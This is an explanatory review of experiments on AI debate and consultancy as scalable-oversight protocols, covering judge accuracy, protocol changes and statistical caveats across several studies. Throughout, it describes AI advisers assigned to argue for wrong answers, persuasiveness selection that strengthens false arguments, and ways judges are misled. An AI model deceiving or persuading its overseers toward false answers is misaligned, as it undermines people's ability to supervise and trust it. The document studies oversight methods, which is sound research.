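An example from a story called *The Cool War* shows how an opponent can help a judge. The question is why Pashkov, a Russian spy, sold small arms to some Cubans. The right answer is that he wanted a scapegoat for his own plans, and the wrong one is that he wanted the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans. After the opening statements of a debate, the judge thought the wrong answer was 70% likely. The honest debater then quoted a passage in which Pashkov leaves an invoice, stolen from the Cubans, on the seat of a stolen car. The judge finished 99% confident in the right answer. In a consultancy on the same question, a consultant argued for the wrong answer and the judge did not reach the right one. Michael and colleagues say they picked this example because it was interesting, so it does not show how often debates go this way.

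Judges developed ways to question a consultant. They asked for quotations from particular lines or for the text around an earlier quotation, and they argued the opposite case themselves to see whether the consultant could disprove it. But a dishonest consultant asked for contrary evidence could simply say the story contained none.

In 46% of the mistaken debate verdicts, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, and in 38%, the judge had missed a clear argument. In a quarter, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. Michael and colleagues did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem, though these had undermined the physics debates at OpenAI. They point out that their debates included quotations and let the judge ask questions, unlike the physics debates.

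### GPT-4 in place of the human debaters

With GPT-4 arguing, judges were right 78% of the time in debates and 80% in consultancies. In the consultancies, they were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 defended the wrong answer but only 74% when it defended the right one. GPT-4 was bad at lying, and often revealed that it was doing so if the judge asked about the other option. This made consultancy a stronger baseline than it had been with human consultants.

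GPT-4 was also a poor debater. It quoted less than half as much new material per round as people did. In debates, 35% of what it quoted repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for human debaters. Judges rated it well below people at engaging with the opponent's points.

Michael and colleagues conclude that as debaters become more skilled, debate gets better and consultancy gets worse. The averages fit this conclusion, but the evidence for it is weak. With GPT-4, the 95% interval for debate's lead over consultancy runs from about −15 to +11 points, which includes the ten-point lead found with human debaters. The human lead is 12 points larger than the GPT-4 lead, but the interval for that difference runs from about −4 to 28 points, which includes zero. The study therefore shows an advantage for debate with human debaters and did not detect one with GPT-4, but it does not establish that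 the advantage depends on who is arguing.

### What changed between the studies

| Feature | Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Michael and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's access to the story | All of it, for 90 seconds | All of it, for up to five minutes per judgment | Quotations only |
| What debate had to beat | Story and quotations without arguments | Story and quotations without arguments | Consultancy |
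| Exchange | One argument per side | One argument and one rebuttal per side | Open-ended, 2.7 rounds on average |
| People arguing | Freelance writers | Freelance writers | Mostly competitive debaters |
| Judge's questions | None | None | Allowed after every round |
| Judge's incentive | Cash for each right answer | Cash that depended on confidence, with an option to abstain | Leaderboard score with a charge for each extra round |

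The result changed from no gain to a gain partly because the comparison changed. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help someone who already has the story and the best quotations, while Michael and colleagues tested whether two opposed advisers are better than one when the judge has neither. Both answers could be right even if the people, questions and rules had been the same.

Of the other differences, access to the story is the most plausible cause. A judge who is right 75% of the time with the story open gains only if the correction rate is more than three times the loss rate, a much higher ratio than a guessing judge needs. Michael and colleagues suggested that the earlier judges may have paid little attention to the arguments because they learned more from skimming the story. Khan and colleagues later found that debate also beat consultancy when the debaters were models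 and the judge could not see the passage, which fits this explanation.

The number of turns has the most direct evidence against it. In the second Parrish study, the same judges did no better after the rebuttals than before. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), which used models trained to debate, judges were also as accurate after one turn as after two. But both experiments fixed the number of turns in advance. Michael and colleagues argue that the possibility of another round matters more than the number of rounds, because a debater who might have to defend a claim later has more reason not to lie.

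The evidence on the remaining features is mostly informal. In early trials, Michael and colleagues found that debates without questions from the judge confused both sides and often ended too soon. Bowman attributed the 84% to several months in which participants came in for several hours a week and discussed how to do the task well. The crowd workers had no comparable training. Competitive debaters may also be better than freelance writers at this kind of argument, but no study had both groups argue the same questions.

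None of the three studies changed the judge's access to the story while keeping everything else the same. The pilot for the two-turn study came close, because its judges answered first from the arguments and quotations with the story hidden, and then again with the story open. Parrish and colleagues used the pilot to choose judges and set the time limit, then left the story open in the main experiment.

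## Model debaters, and what remains when the judge can read the passage (2024)

In the winter of 2023–24, Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison between debate and consultancy on QuALITY, with language models doing all the arguing. As in the study by Michael and colleagues, the judge saw only the parts of the story that the advisers quoted. GPT-4 had argued too poorly in that study to give debate an advantage. Khan and colleagues used a newer model and selected its most persuasive arguments, and they found that debate had a large advantage with both model and human judges. They also changed parts of the protocol one at a time and tried debate on questions with no hidden text. These experiments are the best evidence on where the advantage came from.

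### How the debaters chose their arguments

In the main experiment, GPT-4-Turbo, released in late 2023, played the debaters, the consultant and the model judge, so the judge's only disadvantage was that it hadn't read the story. Much stronger models have since replaced all those in the study, and its accuracy figures reflect what models could do then.

Before each turn, a debater wrote 16 candidate arguments. Another copy of GPT-4-Turbo, which could not see the story either, read each candidate alongside a dummy reply in which the opponent merely claimed to be right, and estimated how likely the debater's side was to be correct. The candidate with the highest estimate went into the transcript. This procedure, called best-of-16 sampling, selects for persuasiveness. It involves no training and does not require knowing the correct answers.

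Khan and colleagues also had to correct for the judges' biases. Model judges preferred longer arguments even when they were worse, so the software rejected any argument shorter than 70 words or longer than 150. The judges were also swayed by which answer was listed first, so they judged every debate twice, with the answers swapped the second time.

For the human experiment, the researchers recruited 30 people and kept the 21 who agreed most with one another and gave the best explanations. They did not select judges by accuracy, because a developer supervising a model on questions without known answers could not measure it. The 21 judges made 953 judgments on 47 questions in the final test.

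### Accuracy and gap recovered

| Judge | Alone | Consultancy | Debate | With passage | Gap recovered by consultancy | Gap recovered by debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% | 13% | 63% |
| People, ceiling of 89% | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% | 62% | 97% |
| People, ceiling of 100% | 60% | 78% | 88% | 100% | 45% | 70% |

The model figures in the table come from only 47 questions, the same ones that people judged. The 95% Wilson interval for the 76% figure runs from about 62% to 86%. Khan and colleagues also ran the model judges on 400 questions, where debate again beat consultancy and recovered 60% of the gap.

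The human ratios are less reliable than the human accuracies because the floor, the ceiling and the debate score come from three different sets of questions. People answered alone on a separate set of 24 questions, and the 89% ceiling is borrowed. The debate score itself was stable, with human judges scoring between 86% and 92% throughout five weeks of preparation while the researchers kept changing the prompts, models and word limits. Debate beat consultancy in every batch that included both. In the final test, its lead was significant whether people only read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) or could also question the models (p = 0.048).

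Human judges' confidence was also a fairly good guide to whether they were right. They gave debate verdicts with at least 75% confidence on 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were correct. Pooling six judges' verdicts on a debate raised accuracy to as much as 98%.

Fleming, in *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, ran the published code on 40 questions for about $60, without selecting arguments for persuasiveness. GPT-4 Turbo scored 40% alone, 82.5% with debate and 85% when it could read the story. With a consultant, it scored 97.5% when the consultant defended the right answer and 32.5% when the consultant defended the wrong one. Fleming gives the average as 57.5%, but those two figures average 65%. The sample is small, but the results suggest that debate can help without best-of-16 sampling.

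The model judge scored only 54% under consultancy partly because it accepted the consultant's answer too readily, about 90% of the time according to Michael's talk. Consultants are assigned the wrong answer half the time, so such a judge cannot score above 60%. Even if it accepts every honest consultant's answer, it must also accept 80% of the dishonest consultants' answers to reach 90% overall. Debate's 22-point lead over consultancy therefore depends heavily on the choice of judge, and the ten-point lead with human judges is a better guide. Michael and others later trained a calibrated judge for the same task, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*.

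### What happens as the advisers become more persuasive

Khan and colleagues made 20 debaters from four models by varying the number of candidate arguments and by letting some debaters revise an argument after criticism. The debaters met in a tournament and argued both sides of each question. Their win rates gave each one an Elo rating, the scale that chess players use. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should win with probability

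1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

GPT-4-Turbo with 16 candidates per turn had a rating of 141, and Claude 2.1 without selection was set at zero. The formula gives GPT-4-Turbo a 69% chance of beating Claude 2.1.

Debaters were more persuasive when they had the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher ratings. When copies of the same debater argued against each other on new questions, judges were also more accurate if the debater had a higher rating. With consultants, however, judges became less accurate as persuasiveness rose. Khan and colleagues suggest that RLHF had already made the models good at defending true answers and bad at defending false ones, so selecting for persuasiveness could improve the arguments for false answers more, and consultancy had no opponent to rebut them.

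The ratings are worse at predicting what persuades people. As expected, human judges were less accurate with two weaker debaters than with GPT-4-Turbo. But they were about equally accurate with those two, whose ratings differed by 139 points.

### Two explanations for the gain

One explanation is that debate helps by finding evidence for the judge. Each side searches the story for lines that support its answer, so the judge sees the best lines for both. A second adviser is still necessary, because a lone consultant has no reason to quote lines that undermine its answer. But the second adviser would help by finding those lines, and the judge could do without its commentary.

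The other explanation is that debate tests claims. Each side points out the other's misreadings and weak inferences, and the judge learns from which claims withstand this criticism. This is closer to the mechanism in the 2018 theorem, where rebuttals lead the judge to a step it can check.

If debate helps judges mainly by testing claims, then letting debaters argue in prose, adding rounds for rebuttal, and letting judges ask questions should all help. If it helps mainly by supplying evidence, these changes should help only when they add new quotations to the transcript.

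The predictions differ most for a judge who can read the story. Under the first explanation, debate should add little beyond saving time finding the right lines, because the judge already has the evidence. Under the second, it should still help, because people and models misread even with the text in front of them.

### Quotations without arguments

Khan and colleagues ran both protocols in three versions to test what the quotations contributed. The advisers could use only quotations, only their own arguments, or both as usual. GPT-4-Turbo again played all the roles.

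Under both protocols, the judge was least accurate when it saw only arguments, since an adviser with the wrong answer could lie more easily. It was most accurate when it saw only quotations, and much more accurate, according to Khan and colleagues, than when it saw both. Adding arguments to the quotations made this judge less accurate because the arguments helped the dishonest side more than the honest one. The researchers kept the arguments in the main experiment because people find that format more natural to read.

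This is strong evidence for the first explanation, with two reservations. First, the experiment removed commentary but not every form of rebuttal, since a debater limited to quotations can still quote a line that contradicts its opponent's. Second, the judge was poor at handling arguments. Model judges sometimes believed quotations that the software had marked as unverified, despite instructions not to. A judge that reasoned better might have gained something from the commentary.

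No human judge saw quotations alone, but 13 of the 16 who answered a questionnaire during the preparation phase said they relied mostly on them. The researchers also read every case in which a human judge chose the wrong answer and labelled the causes, allowing several per case.

| Cause of a wrong verdict | Share of wrong debate verdicts | Share of wrong consultancy verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| The adviser with the right answer chose quotations poorly | 67% | 13% |
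| The judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | Does not apply | 74% |
| The honest debater did not answer the opponent's arguments adequately | 26% | Does not apply |
| The right answer was hard to show with quotations | 26% | 5% |
| The judge misread something or missed key evidence | 25% | 11% |

In both protocols, the usual problem was that the judge never saw the decisive line. In debates, this was often because the honest debater had overlooked it or repeated an earlier quotation. Poor rebuttals also contributed to about a quarter of the wrong debate verdicts, so rebuttal probably helped human judges somewhat. The questions were also meant to be difficult to settle by quotation. Khan and colleagues left out questions that readers thought needed very little of the story, and Michael and colleagues told GPT-4 in its debate prompt that a small quotation would rarely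 be enough.

### More rounds and questions from the judge

Debaters wrote their arguments simultaneously in each round, so a one-round debate contained no rebuttals. If the gain came mainly from testing claims, accuracy should have risen from the second round onwards. Khan and colleagues tried up to six rounds and found that model judges did best after one or two. GPT-4-Turbo stayed accurate in longer debates, while GPT-3.5-Turbo became much less accurate after the second round. They used three rounds in the main experiment to leave time for a criticism and a defence, not because the third round improved the verdict.

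These debates do not fairly test the 2018 theory's prediction that accuracy would grow with the number of rounds. The rules did not require the debaters to narrow the dispute to a single step, and the judge had to assess the whole transcript.

In later rounds, the copy of GPT-4-Turbo that selected arguments gave higher ratings to the honest side's candidates and lower ratings to the dishonest side's, which suggests that the exchange favoured the truth. This is hard to reconcile with another conclusion in the same paper. Khan and colleagues found no gain in accuracy over the rounds and inferred that the dishonest debater probably becomes more persuasive. The ratings may be a poor guide to the final verdict, because the selecting model compared each new argument with a dummy reply instead of the opponent's real one.

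Questions from the judge did not help either. People were equally accurate whether they could question the debaters or only read a transcript. Khan and colleagues found this surprising, since questions let judges steer the debate towards whatever they are unsure about. Model judges did worse when a model asked questions on the judge's behalf. Kenton and colleagues left debates with questions out of their experiments because the questions had not helped human judges. In Fleming's experiment, the judge was right 30 times out of 40 when it could ask questions and 33 times when it could not.

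In consultancy, by contrast, accuracy rose with the number of rounds, because the more questions the judge asked, the less likely it was to believe the consultant. Questions and extra rounds seem to matter when they are the judge's only defence against a one-sided selection of evidence, and to matter less when there is an opponent.

The evidence on rounds comes from model judges, and people may differ. None of the human judges who answered the questionnaire said they usually decided after the first round, and 44% thought more than three rounds would be useful.

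### Questions with no hidden text

Before turning to QuALITY, Khan and colleagues tried using debate to improve a model's answers to ordinary benchmark questions. GPT-4 argued for two possible answers, and another copy with the same information and ability judged between them. On nine of ten benchmarks, debate was less accurate than a single model answering directly. The exception was TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions.

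The comparison slightly favours the single model, because its score on each benchmark was the best of four prompting methods: asking the question plainly, adding five worked examples, asking for step-by-step reasoning, and asking for a plan first. But debate lost even though models that had to defend a wrong answer to questions like these often conceded, which should have made the judge's task easier.

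The unaided model was right more than 70% of the time on all ten benchmarks. At 70% accuracy, advice helps only if its correction rate is more than 2.3 times its loss rate. A judge with the same knowledge as its advisers also has little to learn from them. Khan and colleagues tried debate on GPQA, where GPT-4 scored under 40%, to see whether it would do better when the judge was usually wrong. They reported an impression that the debaters knew too little to build a persuasive case, but gave no figures for this trial.

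Khan and colleagues also tried a weaker judge. Claude 2 judged debates between two copies of GPT-4 and did no better on MMLU than when it answered alone. This early test of a capability gap is the least favourable result for the idea that debate tests claims, because GPT-4 should have been able to expose errors that Claude 2 would have missed. The researchers suspected that Claude 2 was too weak to weigh the arguments, and recommended trying again with the next generation of models.

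The first explanation predicts these failures, because without a source text debaters have no passages to fetch. But removing the text also removed the verified quotations, the debaters' only way to prove anything to the judge. Khan and colleagues expect debate to need evidence the judge can trust, such as simulators in mathematics or experimental data in physics. Debaters may have been unable to test claims on the benchmark questions because they lacked such evidence.

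### When the judge can also read the story

Khan and colleagues did not test debate with a judge who could read the story. Their model judge scored 92.5% when it read the story with no adviser, about 17 points higher than when it had only a debate. If it had received both, debate could have added at most 7.5 points, or three or four of the 47 questions. For debate to add anything, the judge would have had to correct its wrong answers at more than 12 times the rate at which it abandoned right ones. An experiment of this size could easily miss a real benefit from testing claims.

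The two studies by Parrish and colleagues come closer, because their judges had the text but not enough time to read it all. In the single-turn study, quotations helped these judges, but adding arguments did not. Rebuttals did not help in the two-turn study either. These results match the evidence-fetching explanation, which predicts that a reader short of time benefits from being shown where to look but not from hearing the case argued.

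Taken together, the experiments on QuALITY suggest that debate's advantage comes mainly from fetching evidence for the judge, at least with the model judges of 2023. They cannot show that testing claims is useless, because nobody ran a one-round debate with quotations only, or gave the judge unlimited time with the story and then added a debate. The effects of fetching evidence and testing claims are easier to separate on problems that the judge can see in full. Elasky and colleagues separated them in 2026 by comparing a judge who saw only the critic's opening statement with one who also saw the later rebuttals.

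## Nine tasks under one set of protocols (2024)

Up to early 2024, nearly all the favourable evidence on debate between language models came from one reading dataset, with judges who could not see the text. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind considered hiding the text an artificial handicap. They expected superhuman AI to surpass people in mathematics, logic, creativity and factual knowledge too, so they wanted to test debate where the judge was less able than the debaters, not just where a text was hidden. They ran debate, consultancy and direct answering on nine tasks, using the same models and closely matched prompts. Three tasks hid a passage from the judge, five were closed questions with no passage, and one combined text with images. Each task had 128 questions, and the experiments took about five million calls to language models.

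### How each dataset became a two-option question

For most of the multiple-choice datasets, Kenton and colleagues kept the correct answer and picked one wrong answer at random. They had to treat the other datasets differently.

| Task | Type | Subject | The two options |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Hidden passage | Long stories | The two-option questions that Khan and colleagues had prepared |
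| BoolQ | Hidden passage | Wikipedia articles | True or false, as in the original |
| GPQA with explanation | Hidden passage | Very hard science, with an expert's explanation as the passage | Correct answer and a random wrong one |
| GPQA | Closed | The same dataset without the explanation | Correct answer and a random wrong one |
| MMLU | Closed | School and college exams | Correct answer and a random wrong one |
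| TruthfulQA | Closed | Common misconceptions | Correct answer and a random wrong one |
| GSM8KQA | Closed | School mathematics | Two short programs, of which only one computes the right number |
| PrOntoQA | Closed | Artificial logic puzzles | A correct chain of reasoning and an altered copy |
| MMMU | Image | College-level questions with pictures | Correct answer and a random wrong one |

For the mathematics task, Gemini Pro 1.0 wrote 32 programs for each problem. The researchers ran them and kept one that gave the right result and one that did not, so the wrong option contains a mistake that a model made. For the logic task, they made the wrong option by swapping "is" and "is not" in the correct reasoning.

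These choices affect how much an adviser can contribute. A random wrong answer is usually easier to reject than the most tempting one, so using one probably makes a judge answering alone more accurate. In the mathematics and logic tasks, the options are complete solutions, so the judge can see the faulty step and a debater can point to it, much as in the 2018 theory.

The three hidden-passage tasks also differ in how much the judge may already know. A judge can't know what happens in an obscure science-fiction story, but it may well know the answer to a BoolQ question. Kenton and colleagues say the passage may be unnecessary for BoolQ and recommend the dataset mainly as a quick first check.

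### Advisers, judges and the statistical test

Gemini Pro 1.5 played all the debaters and consultants in the main experiment. The judges were Gemma 7B (a small model with openly available weights), GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. All four were in use in early 2024, and today's models are far stronger.

Debates ran for three rounds, and both sides wrote each round's argument at the same time. A debater produced four candidate arguments per turn, and Gemini Pro 1.5 chose the most persuasive. A consultant argued every question twice, once for each option. The judge questioned consultants between rounds but could not question debaters. Under every protocol, the judge gave its verdict without writing out its reasoning.

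The set-up slightly favoured debate over consultancy. Advisers could write up to 150 words a turn under both protocols, so a judge could read 900 words of debate but only 450 of consultancy. Khan and colleagues had avoided this by giving consultants twice the space. Kenton and colleagues also describe selecting the best of four arguments for debaters, but not for consultants. Neither difference is likely to explain much, because accuracy hardly changed when the team cut debates to one round or dropped the selection.

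The study used a paired permutation test to compare two protocols. For each question, the test randomly either swaps the two protocols' results or leaves them as they are. It then recalculates the difference in accuracy, and repeats the whole process 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of these shuffles that produce a difference at least as large as the real one.

The number of questions limits what such a test can detect. If two protocols lead the judge to different verdicts on a quarter of the questions, the 95% margin of error on the difference in accuracy is about 4 points for all 640 closed questions, 5 points for the 384 hidden-passage questions and 9 points for a single task of 128. (The researchers asked most questions twice with the options in the opposite order, which should reduce these margins a little.) The test could therefore easily miss a benefit of two or three points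 on closed questions.

### Debate against direct answering

| Judge | Hidden passage | Closed | Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No gain | Debate worse | Not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | Debate better | Debate better (p = 0.037) | Not tested |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Debate better | No clear difference (p = 0.1) | Not tested |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Debate better | Debate worse | No clear difference (p = 0.11) |

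On the hidden-passage tasks, three of the four judges were more accurate with debate than they were alone or with consultancy. This extended the result on QuALITY to other texts and models. The exception was Gemma 7B. Kenton and colleagues say in one place that it did no better with debate than alone, and imply in another that it did worse.

Every judge did better answering from the passage than judging a debate about it. This was true even of Gemma 7B, although the debates ran for three rounds between two copies of a much stronger model. If a developer can show the judge the source, these results give no reason to use a debate instead, at least when the passage is short enough for the judge to read.

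On closed questions, debate again beat consultancy, which was easy to beat because the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. Whether debate also beat direct answering depended on the judge, and Kenton and colleagues gave some judges more weight than others. They thought Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from either protocol. Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging copies of itself, so the advisers had neither more information nor more ability than the judge. That left GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 as the best guides to oversight of a stronger model, and debate gave them little or no advantage over direct answering.

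This is a sensible way to read the results, and it changes what the reversal means. The reversal appears only with Gemini Pro 1.5 as judge, where there was no capability gap. For the two judges with a useful gap, debate's advantage shrank (GPT-3.5) or vanished (Gemini Pro 1.0).

Kenton and colleagues found the two judges roughly equal in ability, and p-values of 0.037 for one and 0.1 for the other do not show that debate affected them differently. The 0.037 is also weaker evidence than it looks, since it comes from one of many comparisons.

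Gemini Pro 1.5's high accuracy on its own helps explain its loss. It answered 84% of closed questions correctly without advice, a figure Kenton and colleagues recorded for a separate experiment in which advisers chose their own side. At that accuracy, advice helps overall only if it corrects the judge's wrong answers at more than five times the rate at which it spoils right ones. Two copies of the judge are unlikely to achieve that when one of them is assigned to the wrong option. The same model had much more to gain from advice on hidden-passage questions, because it started without the text.

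### The image task

MMMU tested whether the results would differ when a question included a picture. Gemini Pro 1.5 was the only one of the four models that could process images, so it had to be both adviser and judge, and it saw the same picture in both roles. The task therefore had no information asymmetry and no capability gap.

Debate and direct answering did not differ clearly (p = 0.11), though with 128 questions, a real difference of several points in either direction could have produced the same p-value. The model alone was right on 71% of these questions, which left more errors to correct than on the closed tasks and lowered the required ratio of correction to loss to about 2.4.

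The comparison with consultancy is also less certain than the paper's summary suggests. In their main discussion, Kenton and colleagues say that consultancy was significantly worse than the other protocols on the image task. But in an appendix they note that the p-value for debate against consultancy was low only for the other two types of task. Debate's lead over assigned consultancy is therefore well supported for text but unclear for images.

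### The same science questions with and without an explanation

Comparing hidden-passage tasks with closed ones also means comparing stories with mathematics and logic, so any difference in results could come from the subject. GPQA avoids part of this problem because Kenton and colleagues used it once as a closed task and once with an expert's explanation that only the debaters could read.

These two versions are the closest the study comes to a controlled comparison, because the baseline, a judge answering alone, sees the same thing in both. If debate helps more in the second version, the extra improvement must come from what the debaters gained or from sampling noise.

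It still doesn't isolate the effect of hiding something from the judge, because giving the debaters the explanation changes several things at once. The questions are so hard that Gemini Pro 1.5 might not be able to identify the right answer without help. The explanation shows both debaters which answer is right, so the honest one can make a sound case where it might previously have been guessing.

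An expert's explanation of a physics problem also supports the right answer throughout, so a dishonest debater has to find support for a wrong answer in a text that contradicts it. This makes the task unusually favourable to the honest side. The stories in QuALITY, by contrast, aren't written to support any of the options, and a debater on the wrong side can often find a line that seems to help.

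Finally, only the version with the explanation includes the quotation checker. On the closed version, debaters can only make assertions.

Setting out who has the explanation shows which experiment is missing:

| Debaters have the explanation | Judge has the explanation | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Debate on closed GPQA |
| Yes | No | Debate on GPQA with a hidden explanation |
| Yes | Yes | Not tested |
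| No debaters | Yes | With-passage answering |

Comparing debate in the first two rows shows the value of better-informed debaters with checkable evidence. Measuring the effect of the judge's access alone would require comparing the second row with the third. Debate may often fail on closed questions because the debaters don't know the answer or can't prove it, and what the judge can see may matter less. The GPQA pair cannot rule this out.

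The comparison between the two versions of GPQA also uses a small sample. Kenton and colleagues tested significance for each type of task as a whole, so none of their p-values applies to GPQA alone. If the two versions used independent samples of 128 questions, chance alone could shift the difference between their debate accuracies by about 12 points.

### Changing the rules of the debate

Kenton and colleagues repeated the experiments with one feature changed at a time. Most changes made little difference:

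| Change | Effect on judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| One round instead of three | No significant effect in debate or consultancy |
| One argument per turn instead of the best of four | No substantial reduction |
| Debaters speak in turn instead of simultaneously | No significant effect |
| Six worked examples for the judge | No consistent benefit |
| Judge writes out its reasoning before the verdict | No benefit, and sometimes a loss |
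| Each question judged in both orders | No significant effect on average |

The 2018 theory predicts that longer debates should help on tasks like the closed ones here, but two further rounds of rebuttal gave these judges no detectable benefit. However, as in Khan and colleagues' experiments, nothing made the debaters narrow their dispute to one step. In the third round, their instructions were to defend their own arguments against the opponent's criticism. The result is therefore evidence only against extra rounds of ordinary argument.

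Kenton and colleagues describe the result as consistent with Khan and colleagues' finding on QuALITY, where longer debates did not help model judges either. Extra rounds made no significant difference in consultancy, even though they let the judge ask more questions.

Judges did no better, and sometimes did worse, when they wrote out their reasoning, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that a weak judge that works through a problem may rely on its own poor reasoning and ignore better reasoning from the advisers. All four judges predate models trained to reason at length before answering, so this result may not hold for current judges.

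When the six worked examples were added to a debate transcript, Gemma 7B failed to give usable answers on QuALITY, GPQA with the explanation, and the mathematics task. After reading some of the transcripts, Kenton and colleagues suspected that the text had become too long for the model. Some of what looks like poor judgment in a very weak model may therefore be trouble handling long inputs.

### Stronger debaters and the advantage of being right

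In the main experiment, the debaters were always Gemini Pro 1.5. To see whether better debaters help the judge, Kenton and colleagues also paired five debaters in 512 one-round debates, drawn equally from the nine tasks. The five were the four models without selection, plus Gemini Pro 1.5 choosing the best of four arguments. They turned the win rates into Elo ratings as Khan and colleagues had, though on a slightly different scale.

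On hidden-passage tasks, Gemini Pro 1.5 was a more accurate judge when the debaters had higher ratings. On closed tasks, the debaters' ratings were closer together and the judge's accuracy varied less. Kenton and colleagues suggest that this is because the judge depends on debaters for information only when it cannot see the passage. The overall effect was weaker than in Khan and colleagues' study, and Kenton and colleagues doubt that the earlier finding applies reliably beyond QuALITY.

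All five debaters won more often when they argued for the correct answer, especially on closed tasks, but on those tasks the judge's own knowledge could produce the same advantage. If Gemini Pro 1.5 ignored the arguments and gave its direct answer, the honest debater would win 84% of the time. To show that debate helped the judge find the truth, we therefore need to compare its performance with debate to its performance when answering directly, and this judge did worse with debate.

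The advisers' training may also have favoured the honest side. Developers had fine-tuned all these models partly for honesty, which may have made them worse at defending a wrong answer. Kenton and colleagues wanted to repeat the study with models trained only to be helpful.

### Are the judges badly prepared?

Kenton and colleagues remained optimistic about debate, partly because they suspected the comparison with direct answering was unfair. Developers use question-answering benchmarks to decide how to fine-tune their models, and users mostly ask direct questions. A model therefore gets a lot of training in answering questions and probably much less in weighing two opposing arguments. They proposed fine-tuning judges on debates, and thought a limited amount might be enough for debate to beat direct answering.

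Some of the results fit this hypothesis. Judges were more strongly swayed by an answer's position in the list in debates than under other protocols, as one might expect from models in an unfamiliar role. Worked examples did not help, which is mild evidence against the hypothesis, though six examples are very little practice. The hypothesis also doesn't explain by itself why the same unpractised judges gained from debate on hidden-passage tasks. Perhaps a judge that is nearly guessing can benefit even from a debate it handles badly.

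The wording of the prompts may have added to the problem. For direct answering, Kenton and colleagues prompted the judge to give the answer it thought most likely to be correct. For debate, they prompted it to decide which debater was right "based on the evidence presented". A judge that took this literally would set aside what it already knew. That does little harm when the question is about a story the judge hasn't read, but on a closed question it could lead the judge to discard a correct answer. None of the variations they tried tested this explanation.

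They also read 24 closed-question debates that Gemini Pro 1.5 had judged wrongly. In the 12 from PrOntoQA, nearly all the mistakes came from the judge's faulty logic, which training might improve. The 12 from TruthfulQA were more varied. In six, the question was ambiguous, and the dishonest debater chose a reading that suited its answer. In two, the honest debater argued poorly. The judge was at fault in three, overlooking part of the question in two and making a logical error in one. The last question could not be settled without outside information that the judge could trust. Training might have prevented the judge's three mistakes, but it could not have supplied the missing information or made the ambiguous questions clear.

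## When the adviser chooses its own answer (2024)

Most of debate's wins over consultancy came against an adviser that had to defend the wrong answer half the time. In *Open consultancy*, Roger called for a stronger baseline that lets the adviser choose its own answer, and urged debate researchers to check that their protocols could beat it. Later in 2024, Kenton and colleagues compared debate with this baseline and found that consultancy did much better when the adviser chose its answer than when the answer was assigned.

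### Training an adviser to pick a side

In Roger's version, the adviser picks an answer and writes a justification, and the judge estimates how likely that answer is to be right. This estimate is the adviser's reward in training. After training, the developer uses whichever answer the adviser picks, without consulting the judge.

Roger meant this protocol to work even with a deceptive adviser. If the best case for the right answer persuades the judge more than the best case for the wrong one, an adviser trained to persuade gets more reward by choosing the right answer. But if the wrong answer is easier to argue for, the same adviser will choose it every time, whereas a consultant that is assigned its answer defends the wrong one only half the time.

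Roger also argued that open consultancy could sometimes beat debate, for instance when judges are erratic. To put invented numbers on his example, suppose a judge scores arguments out of 100. Arguments for the right answer average 52 and those for the wrong answer average 48, both with a standard deviation of 20. A debate compares one argument from each side, so the right side scores higher only about 56% of the time. An open consultant that knows the averages but can't predict the noise does best by always arguing for the right answer.

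Roger also gave the example of a mathematical claim that only a long calculation can settle. A debater with an assigned side has little reason to start the calculation in front of the judge, since the result may favour the opponent. An open consultant can calculate first and then argue for the answer it found. He gave a 70% chance that open consultancy, with training, would beat both debate and assigned consultancy on the QuALITY stories, and a 50% chance on GPQA's science questions.

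Readers of the post disputed some of this. The example of the erratic judge assumes that an argument is equally convincing whether or not the judge sees the opposing one, an assumption Roger himself called somewhat unrealistic. One commenter pointed out that someone could write plausible arguments both that the square root of 3 is rational and that it is irrational. A judge who hears only one of these arguments might accept it, but in a debate the judge has to compare them.

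Another commenter, who had worked on the earlier debate experiments, defended assigning the wrong answer half the time. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% by deferring to it without supervising anything, so it is hard to tell protocols apart. Starting every protocol at even odds makes it easier to see how much the judge learns from each. The commenter added that researchers should compare open consultancy with a version of debate in which the model also chooses its answer. Roger agreed that random assignment made sense for researchers trying to get debate to work.

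### Sorting the old transcripts

Kenton and colleagues tested open roles using existing consultancies and debates, without training any models or generating new arguments. They asked the adviser, Gemini Pro 1.5, each question directly, with the passage if there was one, to see which answer it chose. For open consultancy, they kept only the consultancies in which the adviser had been assigned that answer. For open debate, they labelled the debater assigned that answer as the protagonist.

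The design of open debate therefore makes its average accuracy almost the same as that of ordinary debate. The results provide new information only when they are split by whether the adviser chose the right answer.

| Task type | Adviser's own answer right | Average judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden passage | 88% | Higher in open consultancy |
| Closed | 84% | Roughly equal overall, with open consultancy ahead for weaker judges |
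| Image | 71% | Roughly equal |

Judges did somewhat better in open consultancy when the adviser was right, but much better in open debate when it was wrong. Kenton and colleagues report that judges in open consultancy were equally convinced whether or not the adviser had chosen correctly. These judges mostly passed on the adviser's answer, so they scored well on average because the adviser was usually right.

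The percentages in the table imply that the adviser chose the wrong answer on only about 46 questions in the hidden-passage tasks, 102 in the closed tasks and 37 in the image task. With 46 questions, an accuracy near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 14 points, so the size of debate's advantage on these errors is uncertain. The code behind the first published results also mistakenly selected transcripts using the judge's direct answers instead of the adviser's. The researchers corrected this after a reader noticed that weak judges would have scored higher by trusting the consultant.

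Reusing old transcripts also limits what the comparison can show. The judges could not know that the adviser believed the answer it was defending. If they had known, they might have deferred more often, which would have helped when the adviser was right and hurt when it was wrong. The second debater also had to oppose the protagonist even when the protagonist was right, so Kenton and colleagues suggested letting both debaters choose their answers in future work.

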